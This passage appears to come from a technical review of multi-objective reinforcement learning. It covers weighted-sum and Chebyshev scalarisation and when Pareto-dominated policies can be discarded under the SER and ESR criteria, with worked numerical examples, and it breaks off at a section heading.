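Lu and colleagues argue that weighted sums are less limited than many researchers believe. They prove that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set if the policies may randomise, which also follows from the polytope result. Every Pareto-optimal vector therefore has the highest weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights.

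They present this as a correction to earlier work, including the survey by Roijers and colleagues. But the survey's illustration of a policy that weighted sums miss includes only deterministic stationary policies, whose value vectors are separate points. The two papers therefore agree about the geometry once the allowed policies are specified.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) cites Lu and colleagues for the claim that training with weighted sums can reach any point on the front. Suitable weights exist for each point, but a solver given those weights usually won't return that point, for reasons Lu and colleagues themselves explain.

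Their running example has two states with two actions each. Whatever the action, the process stays in its current state with probability 1/2, and the discount factor is 0.5. The actions in the first state earn (1, 5) or (5, 1), and those in the second earn (10, 1) or (5, 2). For runs that start in the first state, the value vectors of the four deterministic stationary policies are:

| Reward in first state | Reward in second state | Value vector | Weights on objective 1 that select it |
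|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | up to 1/6 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | 1/2 and above |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | none |

None of the four dominates another, but a mixture of the second and third policies dominates the last one.

Suppose a decision maker's utility is the smaller of the two average returns. The best vector is then (7.25, 7.25), which lies on the edge between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). This vector maximises the weighted sum only when the weight is exactly 1/2. At any other weight, one of the corners scores higher. At 1/2, every point on the edge has the same weighted sum of 7.25, so the solver may return any of them. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which makes a corner even more likely. The best corner for this decision maker is (6.5, 8), with a utility of 6.5.

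One solution is to compute the corners first and then mix them. Choosing (6.5, 8) with probability 7/8 and (12.5, 2) with probability 1/8 gives (7.25, 7.25).

Lu and colleagues instead add an entropy bonus to the reward for every objective. The bonus is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the actions. It rounds off the flat sides of the achievable set, so each choice of weights has a single best value vector and similar weights give similar vectors.

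In the mining example, a bonus equal to the entropy (in natural logarithms) gives average yields of (4.84, 4.84) at equal weights. These fall short of (5, 5) because the bonus makes the policy sometimes choose the middle site. Raising the first weight to 0.55 changes the yields to about (6.15, 3.56), whereas without the bonus the solver would jump to (9, 1).

The resulting algorithm, CAPQL, earned higher returns than earlier methods in four simulated robot tasks, and its results varied less between training runs than those of its closest competitor. In one task, making the bonus too large reduced final performance. The tests measured average weighted return over randomly drawn weights, which a set of corner policies is enough to maximise. They therefore show that training became more stable, but provide little evidence of how well the algorithm finds points between corners.

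### Experiments with weighted sums

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (November 2025), Shah and Jeewa tested how many policies weighted sums find. They used a version of the submarine problem that has ten Pareto-optimal solutions and places more valuable treasures farther away. Two of the methods they compared used Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each action in each state. These methods kept a separate estimate for each objective and combined the estimates to choose an action.

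The first method combined them with a weighted sum. The second used the Chebyshev function, which measures how far each objective is from an ideal value, multiplies these distances by the weights and takes the largest. The action with the smallest result wins. Shah and Jeewa trained both methods with 11 weight settings, for 400,000 steps each. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights because it keeps whole sets of undominated vectors. The results are averages over ten trials:

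| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev function | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Hypervolume is the area that the solutions dominate, measured from a reference point that is poor on both objectives, here (0, −50). The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions but still reached 97% of the true hypervolume. The farthest treasure alone accounts for about 96% of it, so hypervolume is a poor guide to how many options a decision maker will see.

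The weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions, with discounted returns of (1, −1) for the nearest treasure and (18.61, −8.64) for the farthest. Their weighted sums are equal when the weight on treasure is about 0.303. Any smaller weight favours the nearest treasure and any larger one the farthest, so trying more weights would not have found other solutions.

Whether the missing solutions matter again depends on which policies are allowed. One missing solution has a return of (13.71, −8.33). Seeking the farthest treasure with probability 0.72 and the nearest otherwise gives an average return of about (13.71, −6.51), the same treasure value in less time. A user who accepts random choices and cares only about average returns therefore loses nothing, but a user who needs a deterministic policy has two options instead of ten.

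The Chebyshev function should in principle select all ten. In the mining example, with (9, 9) as the ideal and equal weights, it selects the middle site, whose score of 2.5 is lower than the outer sites' 4. But the function works poorly with step-by-step learning. Suppose the ideal is (3, 3) and a run earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The total matches the ideal, yet each step is 3 short on one objective. Kanazawa and Gupta note that this kind of nonlinearity rules out the Bellman equation, the recursive relation that Q-learning relies on. This probably explains much of the gap between the three solutions found and the ten that exist. Shah and Jeewa also observed that both weight-based methods found some solutions during training and later lost them.

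In Shah and Jeewa's second environment, an agent moves through four rooms and collects three kinds of objects. The weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev function, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. They used 64 weight settings, but the weighted sum found only 14 solutions according to their text, or 12 according to their results table. The Chebyshev function found 11 and 9, respectively. Many settings would be expected to lead to the same policy when each corner of the convex hull is best for a range of weights. The true front is unknown, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of states, so it is unclear how many solutions both methods missed.

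Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*GraphAllocBench*, 2026) used a smoothed version of the Chebyshev function to train policies that distribute a city's resources. They consider it more robust than weighted sums when the front bends inwards, but it still had difficulty when the front was also broken into separate pieces. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until production exceeded five units. The trained policy often produced some units but too few to earn the reward, which wasted resources.

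Poor coverage of the front can also come from training rather than from the geometry. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. They found that the objectives pulled the network in opposing directions in 36 to 53% of training steps, and that combining the objectives early in each update cancelled 60 to 65% of the learning signal. Their method processes each objective separately and applies the weights only at the end. It still uses weighted sums, but it produced broader fronts than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

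However, their method also penalises the network for behaving too similarly under different weights. In a finite problem, the same corner is usually the best policy for similar weights, so this penalty can push the network away from the optimum, much as the entropy bonus does. The penalty may do less harm in robot control tasks with continuous actions, where the front can be curved and the best policy can change gradually with the weights.

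## Utility of the average: when dominated policies can be dropped

The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion applies a utility function, which need not be a weighted sum, to the value vector of average returns. It suits decision makers who experience the average of many runs. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company whose servers process many video-editing jobs every day, and which cares about its average power consumption, throughput and latency.

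SER may fit only some of a person's concerns. Mertens and colleagues also describe an employer who assigns three workers to tasks with toxic substances. Chronic damage depends on each worker's average dose over many months, which SER can handle. But a high dose on a single day can also cause harm, and the average doesn't show daily doses.

For concerns that depend on averages, a planner can safely discard Pareto-dominated policies provided that the utility function is strictly increasing, the model includes every objective that matters, and the decision maker would allow the dominating policies.

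### The guarantee

Suppose that a policy π is optimal for a strictly increasing utility function u, but another allowed policy π′ Pareto-dominates it.

1. By the definition of dominance, V(π′) is at least as high as V(π) on every objective and higher on at least one.
2. Since u is strictly increasing, u(V(π′)) > u(V(π)).
3. So π is not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof does not depend on the shape of u, which may have curves, kinks or jumps. Luo and Pappas mention a device that ages more than twice as fast when it transmits twice as often. No weighted sum can express the resulting maintenance costs, but the proof still applies.

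Dropping all dominated policies at once also requires that each be dominated by a policy that remains. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that in a finite problem every policy outside the Pareto front is dominated by some policy on it. This can fail if the set of allowed policies is badly defined. Suppose two actions are worth (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a policy must give both a positive probability. Every allowed policy is then dominated by one that takes the second action slightly more often, so the front is empty. Requiring a probability of at least 1% for each action fixes this, because the policy worth (0.99, 0.99) is then the best.

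### Optima between the corners

In the mining example, the three sites yield (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) tonnes of two minerals. Suppose the owner's utility is the product of the two average yields, which is strictly increasing when both are positive. The outer sites score 9 each and the middle site scores 16. A fair coin toss between the outer sites has the value vector (5, 5) and scores 25, the best possible score. This vector is the midpoint of an edge of the achievable set.

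With more than two objectives, the best policy may have to mix more than two deterministic policies. Suppose there are three minerals and three sites, which yield (10, 1, 1), (1, 10, 1) and (1, 1, 10). If the utility is the product of the three averages, a single site scores 10, an equal mixture of two sites scores 30.25, and an equal mixture of all three scores 64. The last mixture yields (4, 4, 4) on average, which lies in the middle of a triangular face of the convex hull.

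With d objectives, a mixture of at most d deterministic policies is enough to maximise utility. Luo and Pappas proved this for long-run averages, and it also holds for discounted rewards. A policy that is optimal for a strictly increasing utility function is Pareto-optimal, so its value vector lies on a face of the achievable set with at most d − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most d of its corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy.

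Some nonlinear utility functions don't require mixing. If the mining company's owner wanted to specialise and used the sum of the squared yields, the outer sites would score 82 and the coin toss 50. This sum is a convex function, meaning that its value at the average of two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Any convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, so a deterministic policy is enough.

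### Ties and targets

A weakly increasing utility function can make a dominated policy optimal, but only in a tie. Qiu and colleagues give an example with one decision and five actions, worth (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2). If a policy must choose one action for certain, the fourth action dominates all the others. But someone who only needs 0.75 or more on the first objective is equally happy with the second action or the fourth. If the requirement were only 0.05, all five actions would tie.

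Roijers and colleagues point out that such ties are harmless. If a dominated policy is optimal, the policy that dominates it has at least the same utility, so it is optimal too. The front therefore still contains an optimal policy if there is one. But a planner who wants to show a user every optimal policy can't discard the dominated ones.

A utility function that falls when an objective becomes too high causes real losses. Suppose that a reservoir operator's two objectives are the average amounts of water delivered to farms and power generated. The crops do best with 5 units of water, and the operator's utility is

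u(v) = v₂ − |v₁ − 5|

A policy worth (8, 4) dominates one worth (5, 3), but its utility is 1, while the dominated policy's is 3. Discarding the dominated policy would lower the operator's utility by 2.

Roijers and colleagues consider such cases rare. They find it hard to think of a utility function that isn't strictly increasing "without employing a highly unnatural notion of reward". They also warn that without this assumption, or a substitute for it, a planner can't discard any policies. The reservoir example suggests that an unnatural notion of reward is easy to adopt by accident, because a planner might use a measured quantity, such as water delivered, as an objective.

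One remedy is to include the water objective twice, as v₁ and as −v₁. The two policies then have values (8, −8, 4) and (5, −5, 3), so neither dominates the other. Rewarding each run for being close to the target instead would evaluate single runs rather than the average.

### Forbidden policies and missing objectives

A policy that dominates another may be unacceptable in practice because it is randomised. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) gives the management of a hydroelectric power plant as a setting where randomised policies are unwelcome. If the mining company also refuses to decide by tossing a coin, it cannot use the policy worth (5, 5), and the middle site, with a product of 16, is the best choice.

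The planner therefore has to apply such rules before testing for dominance. If it computes the front with randomised policies included and deletes them afterwards, it first drops the middle site, which the coin toss dominates, and then drops the coin toss, which the rule forbids. This leaves the two outer sites, which score only 9 each.

Dominance can also mislead if the model leaves out something the decision maker cares about. Suppose energy plan A costs 100 and emits 20 units of carbon, while plan B costs 101 and emits 21. Plan A dominates plan B on these two objectives. But suppose the effect on the landscape also matters, and plan A scores 2 on it while plan B scores 9. If the utility is the landscape score minus cost and emissions, plan B has a higher utility (−113) than plan A (−118).

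Adding a missing objective can make a dominated policy undominated, as it does here. It can make an undominated policy dominated only if another policy has exactly the same values on all the old objectives. Leaving out objectives therefore tends to make the front too small.

Researchers in planning and engineering have worried for decades about discarding dominated solutions when the model may omit some objectives. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, a 1982 article on land-use planning, observes that many solutions can be almost equal on the modelled issues but drastically different as plans, and that some may be much better on issues the model omits. Zechman and Ranjithan, in *Are the "Best" Solutions to a Real Optimization Problem Always Found*, question whether the best solution must be undominated when some objectives are not clearly defined. *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality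 in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021) likewise criticizes Pareto methods for generally assuming that the planner knows all the objectives and can model them.

A common response is to keep solutions that are slightly worse than the best on the modelled objectives. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) used interviews to find out what stakeholders in an energy transition wanted. They used these objectives to guide a search for near-optimal plans, then ranked 691 alternatives by the stakeholders' preferences. In the example above, a 5% margin on each objective would keep plan B. But no fixed margin is always enough, because a missing objective could justify a larger sacrifice.

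### The Chebyshev function

As a utility function, the Chebyshev function scores a value vector v by its largest weighted distance from a reference point z:

u(v) = −max over i of wᵢ |zᵢ − vᵢ|

If the reference is above every achievable value, this function can select any Pareto-optimal vector v, including those that weighted sums miss. The planner sets each weight wᵢ in proportion to 1/(zᵢ − vᵢ), so that v has the same weighted distance on every objective. Any other vector that scores as well as v must be at least as close to the reference, and so at least as high as v, on every objective. No such vector exists, because v is undominated.

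This also shows that the guarantee cannot be extended without knowing more about the utility function. The basic Chebyshev function is only weakly increasing, but Roijers and colleagues describe a version that also subtracts a very small multiple of the sum of the weighted distances. This version is strictly increasing when the reference point is above the achievable range. If there are finitely many value vectors and the multiple is small enough, v still has the highest utility. Every Pareto-optimal value vector is therefore optimal for some strictly increasing utility function, so a planner who knows only that u is strictly increasing has to keep them all.

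The extra term also prevents ties. In the five-action example, let the reference be (0.81, 0.71), just above the best value on each objective, and the weights be 0.99 and 0.01. Under the basic function, the second and fourth actions both score −0.0099 because only the distance on the first objective counts. A solver could therefore return the second action, although the fourth dominates it. Qiu and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if it alone has the best score.

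#### Where to put the reference point

If the reference lies inside the achievable range, the Chebyshev function lowers the score of policies that exceed it. Rodriguez-Soto describes the function as monotonically increasing but uses the reference (3.5, 20) in an example where the first objective can reach 4. With that example's weights of 1 and 1/19, (3.5, 20) scores 0 and (4, 20) scores −0.5, although (4, 20) dominates. Subtracting the sum of distances lowers the score further, because exceeding the reference also adds to the sum.

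The absolute value causes the problem. Without it, the weighted shortfall is wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ), which is negative when a policy exceeds the reference. Both vectors then score 0, so the excess adds no penalty. Qiu and colleagues define the function without the absolute value.

A smoothed version goes further and rewards the excess:

u(v) = −μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)/μ)

If all the weights are positive, this function is strictly increasing, whatever the reference. With μ = 1 and the same reference and weights, (3.5, 20) scores −0.69 and (4, 20) scores higher, at −0.47. The parameter μ controls the smoothing. For very small μ, the function is close to the basic one, and for very large μ it ranks policies like a weighted sum. In the mining example with equal weights and the reference (9, 9), it prefers the middle site to the outer ones only if μ is below about 3.8.

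Researchers usually try to place the reference at or above the best achievable values. In *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Perny and Weng solve one single-objective problem per objective and use the best values as the reference. Qiu and colleagues add a small constant to these values, which keeps the weights finite for policies that reach the maximum on some objective. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales returns to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training, and sets the reference above 1.

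*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) reports that the choice of reference strongly affects how well an algorithm approximates the front. Some algorithms fix the reference in advance, and others adjust it during the search. If the formula includes the absolute value, a reference fixed too low could steer the search towards dominated policies once the search finds good ones.

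#### Computing the best policy

The Chebyshev function rules out the usual step-by-step planning methods, but Perny and Weng found that linear programming can still optimise it. Their programme uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, and one extra variable t. It minimises t under the usual flow equations and the condition

wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ) ≤ t for every objective i

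They also add the small sum of distances to what the programme minimises. Since V is linear in the occupancy measure, all these conditions are linear.

Perny and Weng tested the method on 100 random problems in which a robot moves around a grid with two conflicting objectives. Weighted sums mostly gave unbalanced results, while the Chebyshev function always gave balanced ones. They then gave each action in the starting state a bonus of 5 on one randomly chosen objective, which made every deterministic policy unbalanced. The Chebyshev solutions were still balanced because the programme can return randomised policies.

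### When no policy is best

The guarantee says that an optimal policy can't be a dominated one, but there may be no optimal policy at all. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, two actions are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility function is

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x > 0

This utility function could describe someone who cares more about the second objective but doesn't want to neglect the first completely. A policy that takes the first action with probability p has the value vector (p, 1 − p). If p is positive, its utility is 2 − p/2, which increases as p gets smaller. But at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. So no policy maximizes utility, even though every policy here is Pareto-optimal.

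Rodriguez-Soto proves that in a finite MOMDP, any continuous utility function has an optimal policy for a given starting state. This is because the achievable set is bounded and includes its boundary, and a continuous function on such a set always reaches a maximum. The optimal policy can also be stationary.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. If the bonus requires x to be at least 0.1, the function still has a jump, but p = 0.1 is optimal, with a utility of 1.95. The original example is a minor problem in practice, since p = 0.01 gives a utility of 1.995, close to the limit of 2. The lack of an exact optimum matters more for algorithms and proofs that assume one exists.

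### When the best policy depends on the starting state

In a single-objective MDP, one policy can be optimal from every state at once. Rodriguez-Soto shows that this can fail with several objectives even if the utility function is smooth and strictly increasing. The example has two states. The only action in the first state earns (1, 0) and leads to the second state, where the choice is between (2, 20) and (3, 1) before the run ends. Rewards are not discounted, and the utility function is

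u(x, y) = √(x² + 1) + y/20

| Choice in the second state | Value from the first state | Utility | Value from the second state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | (3, 20) | 4.16 | (2, 20) | 3.24 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 4.17 | (3, 1) | 3.21 |

The best plan is to take (3, 1) when starting from the first state and (2, 20) when starting from the second. Randomising doesn't help, because every mixture has a lower utility than the better of the two choices.

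Rodriguez-Soto calls policies like this "contradictory", because they seem optimal at the start but later include choices that are inferior under the same utility function. Here, though, the contradiction arises only if the user forgets the reward of (1, 0) from the first step. If the user still counts it, the choice in the second state is again between totals of (3, 20) and (4, 1), and the original plan is still best.

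The problem does not occur if the utility function is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, because such a function ranks value vectors in the same order as the weighted sum. Rodriguez-Soto proves that one deterministic stationary policy is then optimal from every state.

For other utility functions, the planner has to decide which starting states to average over before testing for dominance. Suppose the mining company can reach the site worth (9, 1) only in dry years and the site worth (1, 9) only in wet years, while the middle site, worth (4, 4), is always open. If both kinds of year are equally likely, going to whichever outer site is open averages (5, 5) and dominates going to the middle site. But once the company knows the year is dry, neither (9, 1) nor (4, 4) dominates the other. If the utility is the product of the two values, the middle site is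 then better, with a utility of 16 compared with 9 for the outer site.

An owner who will mine for many years and cares about the long-run average should still choose the outer sites. For an owner with a one-year licence, the dominance test would have removed the better option.

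## Utility of each run: how a dominated policy can be best

Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), which averages the utilities of individual runs, a Pareto-dominated policy can be the best one. This can happen even if the utility function is strictly increasing and the model includes every objective that matters.

### A treatment that happens once

Röpke and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient who is choosing a treatment plan with a doctor. The two objectives are the treatment's efficacy, v₁, and the patient's comfort, v₂. The patient wants a balance between them, so the example uses the product as the utility function, u(v) = v₁v₂. The doctor proposes two treatments:

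- Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability 1/2.
- Treatment B gives (0.45, 0.45) for certain.

Treatment A has the value vector (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B's (0.45, 0.45). A doctor who showed the patient only the Pareto front would offer only A. But A always scores 0 on one of the two objectives, so their product is always 0 and A's expected utility is 0, while B's is 0.45² = 0.2025. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), A's utility is 0.25, because SER applies the utility function to the average outcome (0.5, 0.5), which no patient gets.

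The reversal also occurs with a strictly increasing utility function. The product is only weakly increasing on these outcomes, because when one objective is zero, raising the other does not change it. The function (v₁ + 0.1)(v₂ + 0.1) is strictly increasing for all non-negative values, and under ESR it gives A a utility of 0.11 and B 0.3025.

Under SER, a dominated policy π cannot be optimal because the policy π′ that dominates it has higher utility: u(V(π′)) > u(V(π)). This inequality still holds for the two treatments, but ESR ranks policies by E[u(G)], and a higher u(V) does not guarantee a higher E[u(G)].

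Keeping policies that are only slightly worse on average does not solve the problem either. A treatment that always gives (0.01, 0.01) has a fiftieth of A's average on each objective, yet a patient whose utility is the product of the two objectives would still prefer it to A.

### The effect of covariance

The covariance of two random quantities is positive if they tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Its definition is

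Cov(G₁, G₂) = E[G₁G₂] − E[G₁]E[G₂]

Since V₁ = E[G₁] and V₂ = E[G₂], rearranging gives the expected utility of someone whose utility is the product:

E[G₁G₂] = V₁V₂ + Cov(G₁, G₂)

The first term on the right is the utility under SER, so for this function the two criteria differ by exactly the covariance. Treatment A has V₁V₂ = 0.25 and a covariance of −0.25, which add up to 0. Treatment B has a covariance of 0 because its outcome is certain. A's first term is larger by only 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475, so B would be better whenever A's covariance is below −0.0475.

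Other smooth utility functions have an approximate version of this formula. Near the value vector V, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

u(G) ≈ u(V) + Σᵢ uᵢ (Gᵢ − Vᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ,ⱼ uᵢⱼ (Gᵢ − Vᵢ)(Gⱼ − Vⱼ)

Here uᵢ and uᵢⱼ are the first and second partial derivatives of u at V. Taking expectations removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average out to zero. The last term becomes a sum over the covariance matrix:

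E[u(G)] ≈ u(V) + ½ Σᵢ,ⱼ uᵢⱼ Cov(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)

With two objectives, the correction to u(V) is

½ u₁₁ Var(G₁) + ½ u₂₂ Var(G₂) + u₁₂ Cov(G₁, G₂)

The variance terms measure the effect of spread within each objective, and the covariance term measures the effect of dependence between the objectives. A weighted sum's second derivatives are all zero, so the correction is zero and the two criteria agree. For the product, u₁₁ and u₂₂ are zero and u₁₂ is 1, which gives the exact formula again.

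The approximation can be rough when outcomes vary a lot. For example, suppose a fair coin toss decides between (9, 1) and (1, 9), and the utility function is log v₁ + log v₂. The utility of the average outcome, (5, 5), is log 25 ≈ 3.22. The expansion lowers this to 2.58, but the true expected utility is log 9 ≈ 2.20.

If the utility function has a jump, the expansion may not apply. The commuter's train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes on average, but one journey in five takes 50 minutes. An express bus costs 6 and always takes 30 minutes. The train dominates the bus because it is cheaper and has the same average time. A commuter who gets a utility of 1 for arriving within 30 minutes, minus 0.01 per unit of cost, has an expected utility of 0.75 from the train and 0.94 from the bus. This commuter cares about the probability of being late, which the variance alone does not determine.

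### Spread within objectives and dependence between them

The reversal can occur even with a single objective, where Pareto dominance means having a higher average. Suppose a person's utility from winning x euros is √x. A gamble that pays 0 or 100 euros with equal chance has an average of 50 euros, which is higher than a certain 40 euros. But the gamble's expected utility is 5, while the utility of the certain 40 euros is about 6.3. Discarding options because they have lower averages therefore ignores risk aversion.

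The dominated option can also be the riskier one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) compares two lotteries for a decision maker with the utility function v₁² + v₂². The first returns (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance. The second returns (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Their value vectors are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so the first lottery dominates the second and has the higher utility under SER, 18 compared with 12.02. Under ESR, the second has the higher utility, 19.4 compared with 19.

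For this utility function, the expected utility is exactly u(V) plus the two variances. The first lottery's variances add 1 and the second's add 7.38. The second lottery also has a covariance of −0.81, but this has no effect because u₁₂ is zero.

To isolate the effect of dependence between the objectives, we can add a treatment C to the hospital example that gives (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal chance. Treatments A and C have the same distribution on each objective, and so the same averages. They differ only in how the objectives depend on each other. The table gives the expected utility of each treatment for three utility functions.

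| Utility function | Sign of u₁₂ | A: (1, 0) or (0, 1) | C: (1, 1) or (0, 0) | B: (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁v₂ | positive | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| √v₁ + √v₂ | zero | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| √(v₁ + v₂) | negative | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Under SER, all three functions rank A and C equally and above B. Under ESR, each function produces a different order. With the second function, A and C tie because utility is a sum of separate terms for each objective, so only the spread of each objective matters. With the third, the objectives are substitutes, so a person with this function likes A because it always gives a total of 1 and dislikes C because it may give nothing.

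Evidence from health economics suggests that the sign of u₁₂ varies between real choices. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2022), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the quality‐adjusted life year model*, found that people preferred quality of life and longevity to be positively correlated, as with the product. The quality-adjusted life year, a standard measure, is itself the product of years of life and their quality. For longevity and wealth, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2018), in *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain*, found that people were averse to correlation when they stood to gain but preferred it when they stood to lose. A planner therefore can't assume that dependence between objectives always helps or always hurts.

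To learn whether a dominated policy matters, one has to ask people how they rank gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. The functions v₁v₂ and log v₁ + log v₂ rank all vectors with positive entries in the same order, because the second is the logarithm of the first, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose one policy gives (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal chance and another always gives (4, 4). The first has the value vector (5, 5), so it dominates the second. Someone whose utility is the product prefers the first policy, because its expected utility is 41 and the second's is 16. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of the product prefers the second, because its expected utility is log 16 and the first's is log 9.

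### Why the reversal needs randomness

If every run of a policy has the same return vector, that vector is the policy's value vector, so E[u(G)] = u(V) and the two criteria agree. With a strictly increasing utility function, a dominated policy can therefore have higher expected utility than the one that dominates it only if at least one of the two policies has returns that vary between runs. The variation may come from the environment, including a random starting state, or from the policy itself.

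When only the policy is random, removing the randomness is at least as good under ESR. If a mixture policy follows π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise, its expected utility is

p E[u(G(π₁))] + (1 − p) E[u(G(π₂))]

This is an average of two numbers, so it can't exceed the larger one. Under SER, the mixture's utility is u(pV(π₁) + (1 − p)V(π₂)), which can be higher than the utility of either policy.

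In the mining example, with the product as the utility, the fair coin toss between the outer sites scores 25 under SER. But it scores only 9 under ESR, because each run yields either (9, 1) or (1, 9), while the middle site yields (4, 4) and scores 16. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) use the same three vectors with the logarithm of the product as the utility and find the same two optima.

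In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018) describe a cook who must gather fish from a river and wood from a forest before a feast. The utility is the number of fish the cook can grill, and grilling each fish takes two pieces of wood. An attempt to catch a fish succeeds with probability 0.1, and an attempt to gather wood with probability 0.9.

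Suppose the cook has time for 100 attempts and tosses a coin to decide whether to spend them all on fish or all on wood. The average haul is 5 fish and 45 pieces of wood, enough to grill 5 fish. But each run yields only fish or only wood, so the cook can never grill any fish and the utility under ESR is 0.

A policy that alternates between actions within a run does not have this problem. When alternating between two actions dominates always taking a third, as in the earlier one-state example, alternating has the same advantage in every run, so every decision maker with a strictly increasing utility function prefers it under either criterion.

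In an environment without randomness, a planner can therefore use Pareto dominance under ESR if the utility function is strictly increasing and the planner compares only deterministic policies. If the planner also considers policies that choose by coin toss, it will discard the middle mining site, which may be the best choice.

### A case study

Röpke and colleagues measured the loss in an example problem with two objectives. They used a learning algorithm that keeps whole return distributions, and then compared the policies it found for two decision makers. One decision maker's utility was the product of the two returns, and the other's was the smaller of the two. These are the highest expected utilities under ESR:

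| Utility function | Best policy on the Pareto front | Best policy overall |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 34.87 | 49.59 |
| Minimum | 5.37 | 6.49 |

The best policy overall is the same for both decision makers, and it is Pareto-dominated. It raises expected utility by 42% for the first decision maker and 21% for the second, compared with choosing from the Pareto front.

We can work out from these numbers why the front does so badly. The expected minimum of two quantities can't exceed the smaller of their averages, so the dominated policy must average at least 6.49 on both objectives. Some policy on the front has averages at least as high, and their product is at least 6.49² ≈ 42.1. But no policy on the front has an expected product above 34.87. The covariance between the two objectives under the dominating policy must therefore be below −7, so its runs that do well on one objective tend to do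 badly on the other.

Röpke and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate the value of keeping dominated policies. It shows that the loss can be large, but not how often such losses occur. Their broader experiments use randomly generated problems, and they expect models of real situations to have more structure.

### Which criterion fits

A common rule is to use SER when someone will carry out a policy many times and ESR when they will carry it out only once. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that supplies several resources to its customers. The company cares about the average amounts, so SER fits. ESR is the better fit for a patient with a serious illness, who goes through a treatment plan once.

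Their third example shows that the choice of criterion depends on whether the utility function applies to an average or to a single run, not on the number of runs. A commuter travels to work hundreds of times a year, but an acceptable average length and comfort does little to make up for the days when the journey is long and uncomfortable. If each journey affects the commuter separately, ESR is the right criterion however often the commuter travels.

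The same policy can require different criteria under different rules. Hayes describes a power plant that runs a policy every day. SER is suitable if the regulator limits emissions over a whole year, because clean days can make up for dirty ones. If the regulator instead fines the plant for each day over the limit, ESR is suitable.

The difference can be large. Suppose daily emissions are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 20, and the limit is 100. The plant would exceed a daily limit on about 40% of days. The yearly average has a standard deviation of about 1, so the chance that it exceeds the same limit is about one in a million.

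It also matters whose utility the planner wants to maximize. A hospital that gives treatment A to thousands of patients will record an average efficacy of 0.5 and an average comfort of 0.5. Multiplying these averages gives a utility of 0.25, although no patient has a utility above 0. A hospital that wants its patients to be well off on average should average their utilities, which is the ESR criterion.

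#### Averages over a few runs

Between a single run and a long-run average lie cases where the utility function applies to the average of n runs. If the runs are independent, the covariance between the two averages is

(1/n²) × n × Cov(G₁, G₂) = Cov(G₁, G₂)/n

because only the n pairs that come from the same run contribute. For the product, the expected utility is therefore

V₁V₂ + Cov(G₁, G₂)/n

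With n = 1 this is the ESR criterion, and as n grows it approaches SER. Treatment A scores 0.25(1 − 1/n), while B scores 0.2025 for every n:

| Number of runs | A | B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2025 | B |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.2025 | B |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.2025 | B |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.2025 | A |
| 100 | 0.2475 | 0.2025 | A |

So a patient who repeats a short course of the treatment and cares only about average efficacy and comfort should choose B for up to five courses and A for six or more. For other smooth utility functions, averaging over n runs also divides the whole second-order correction by n. The larger this correction is relative to the dominating policy's advantage in u(V), the more runs are needed before SER gives the right answer.

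Independence is a strong assumption. If the patient's body determines which outcome treatment A produces, the outcome will be the same in every course, and A will score 0 however many courses the patient takes. More generally, if the efficacy of A has a correlation ρ between any two courses, its score is 0.25(1 − 1/n)(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.19 or more, A never overtakes B.

### Several timescales at once

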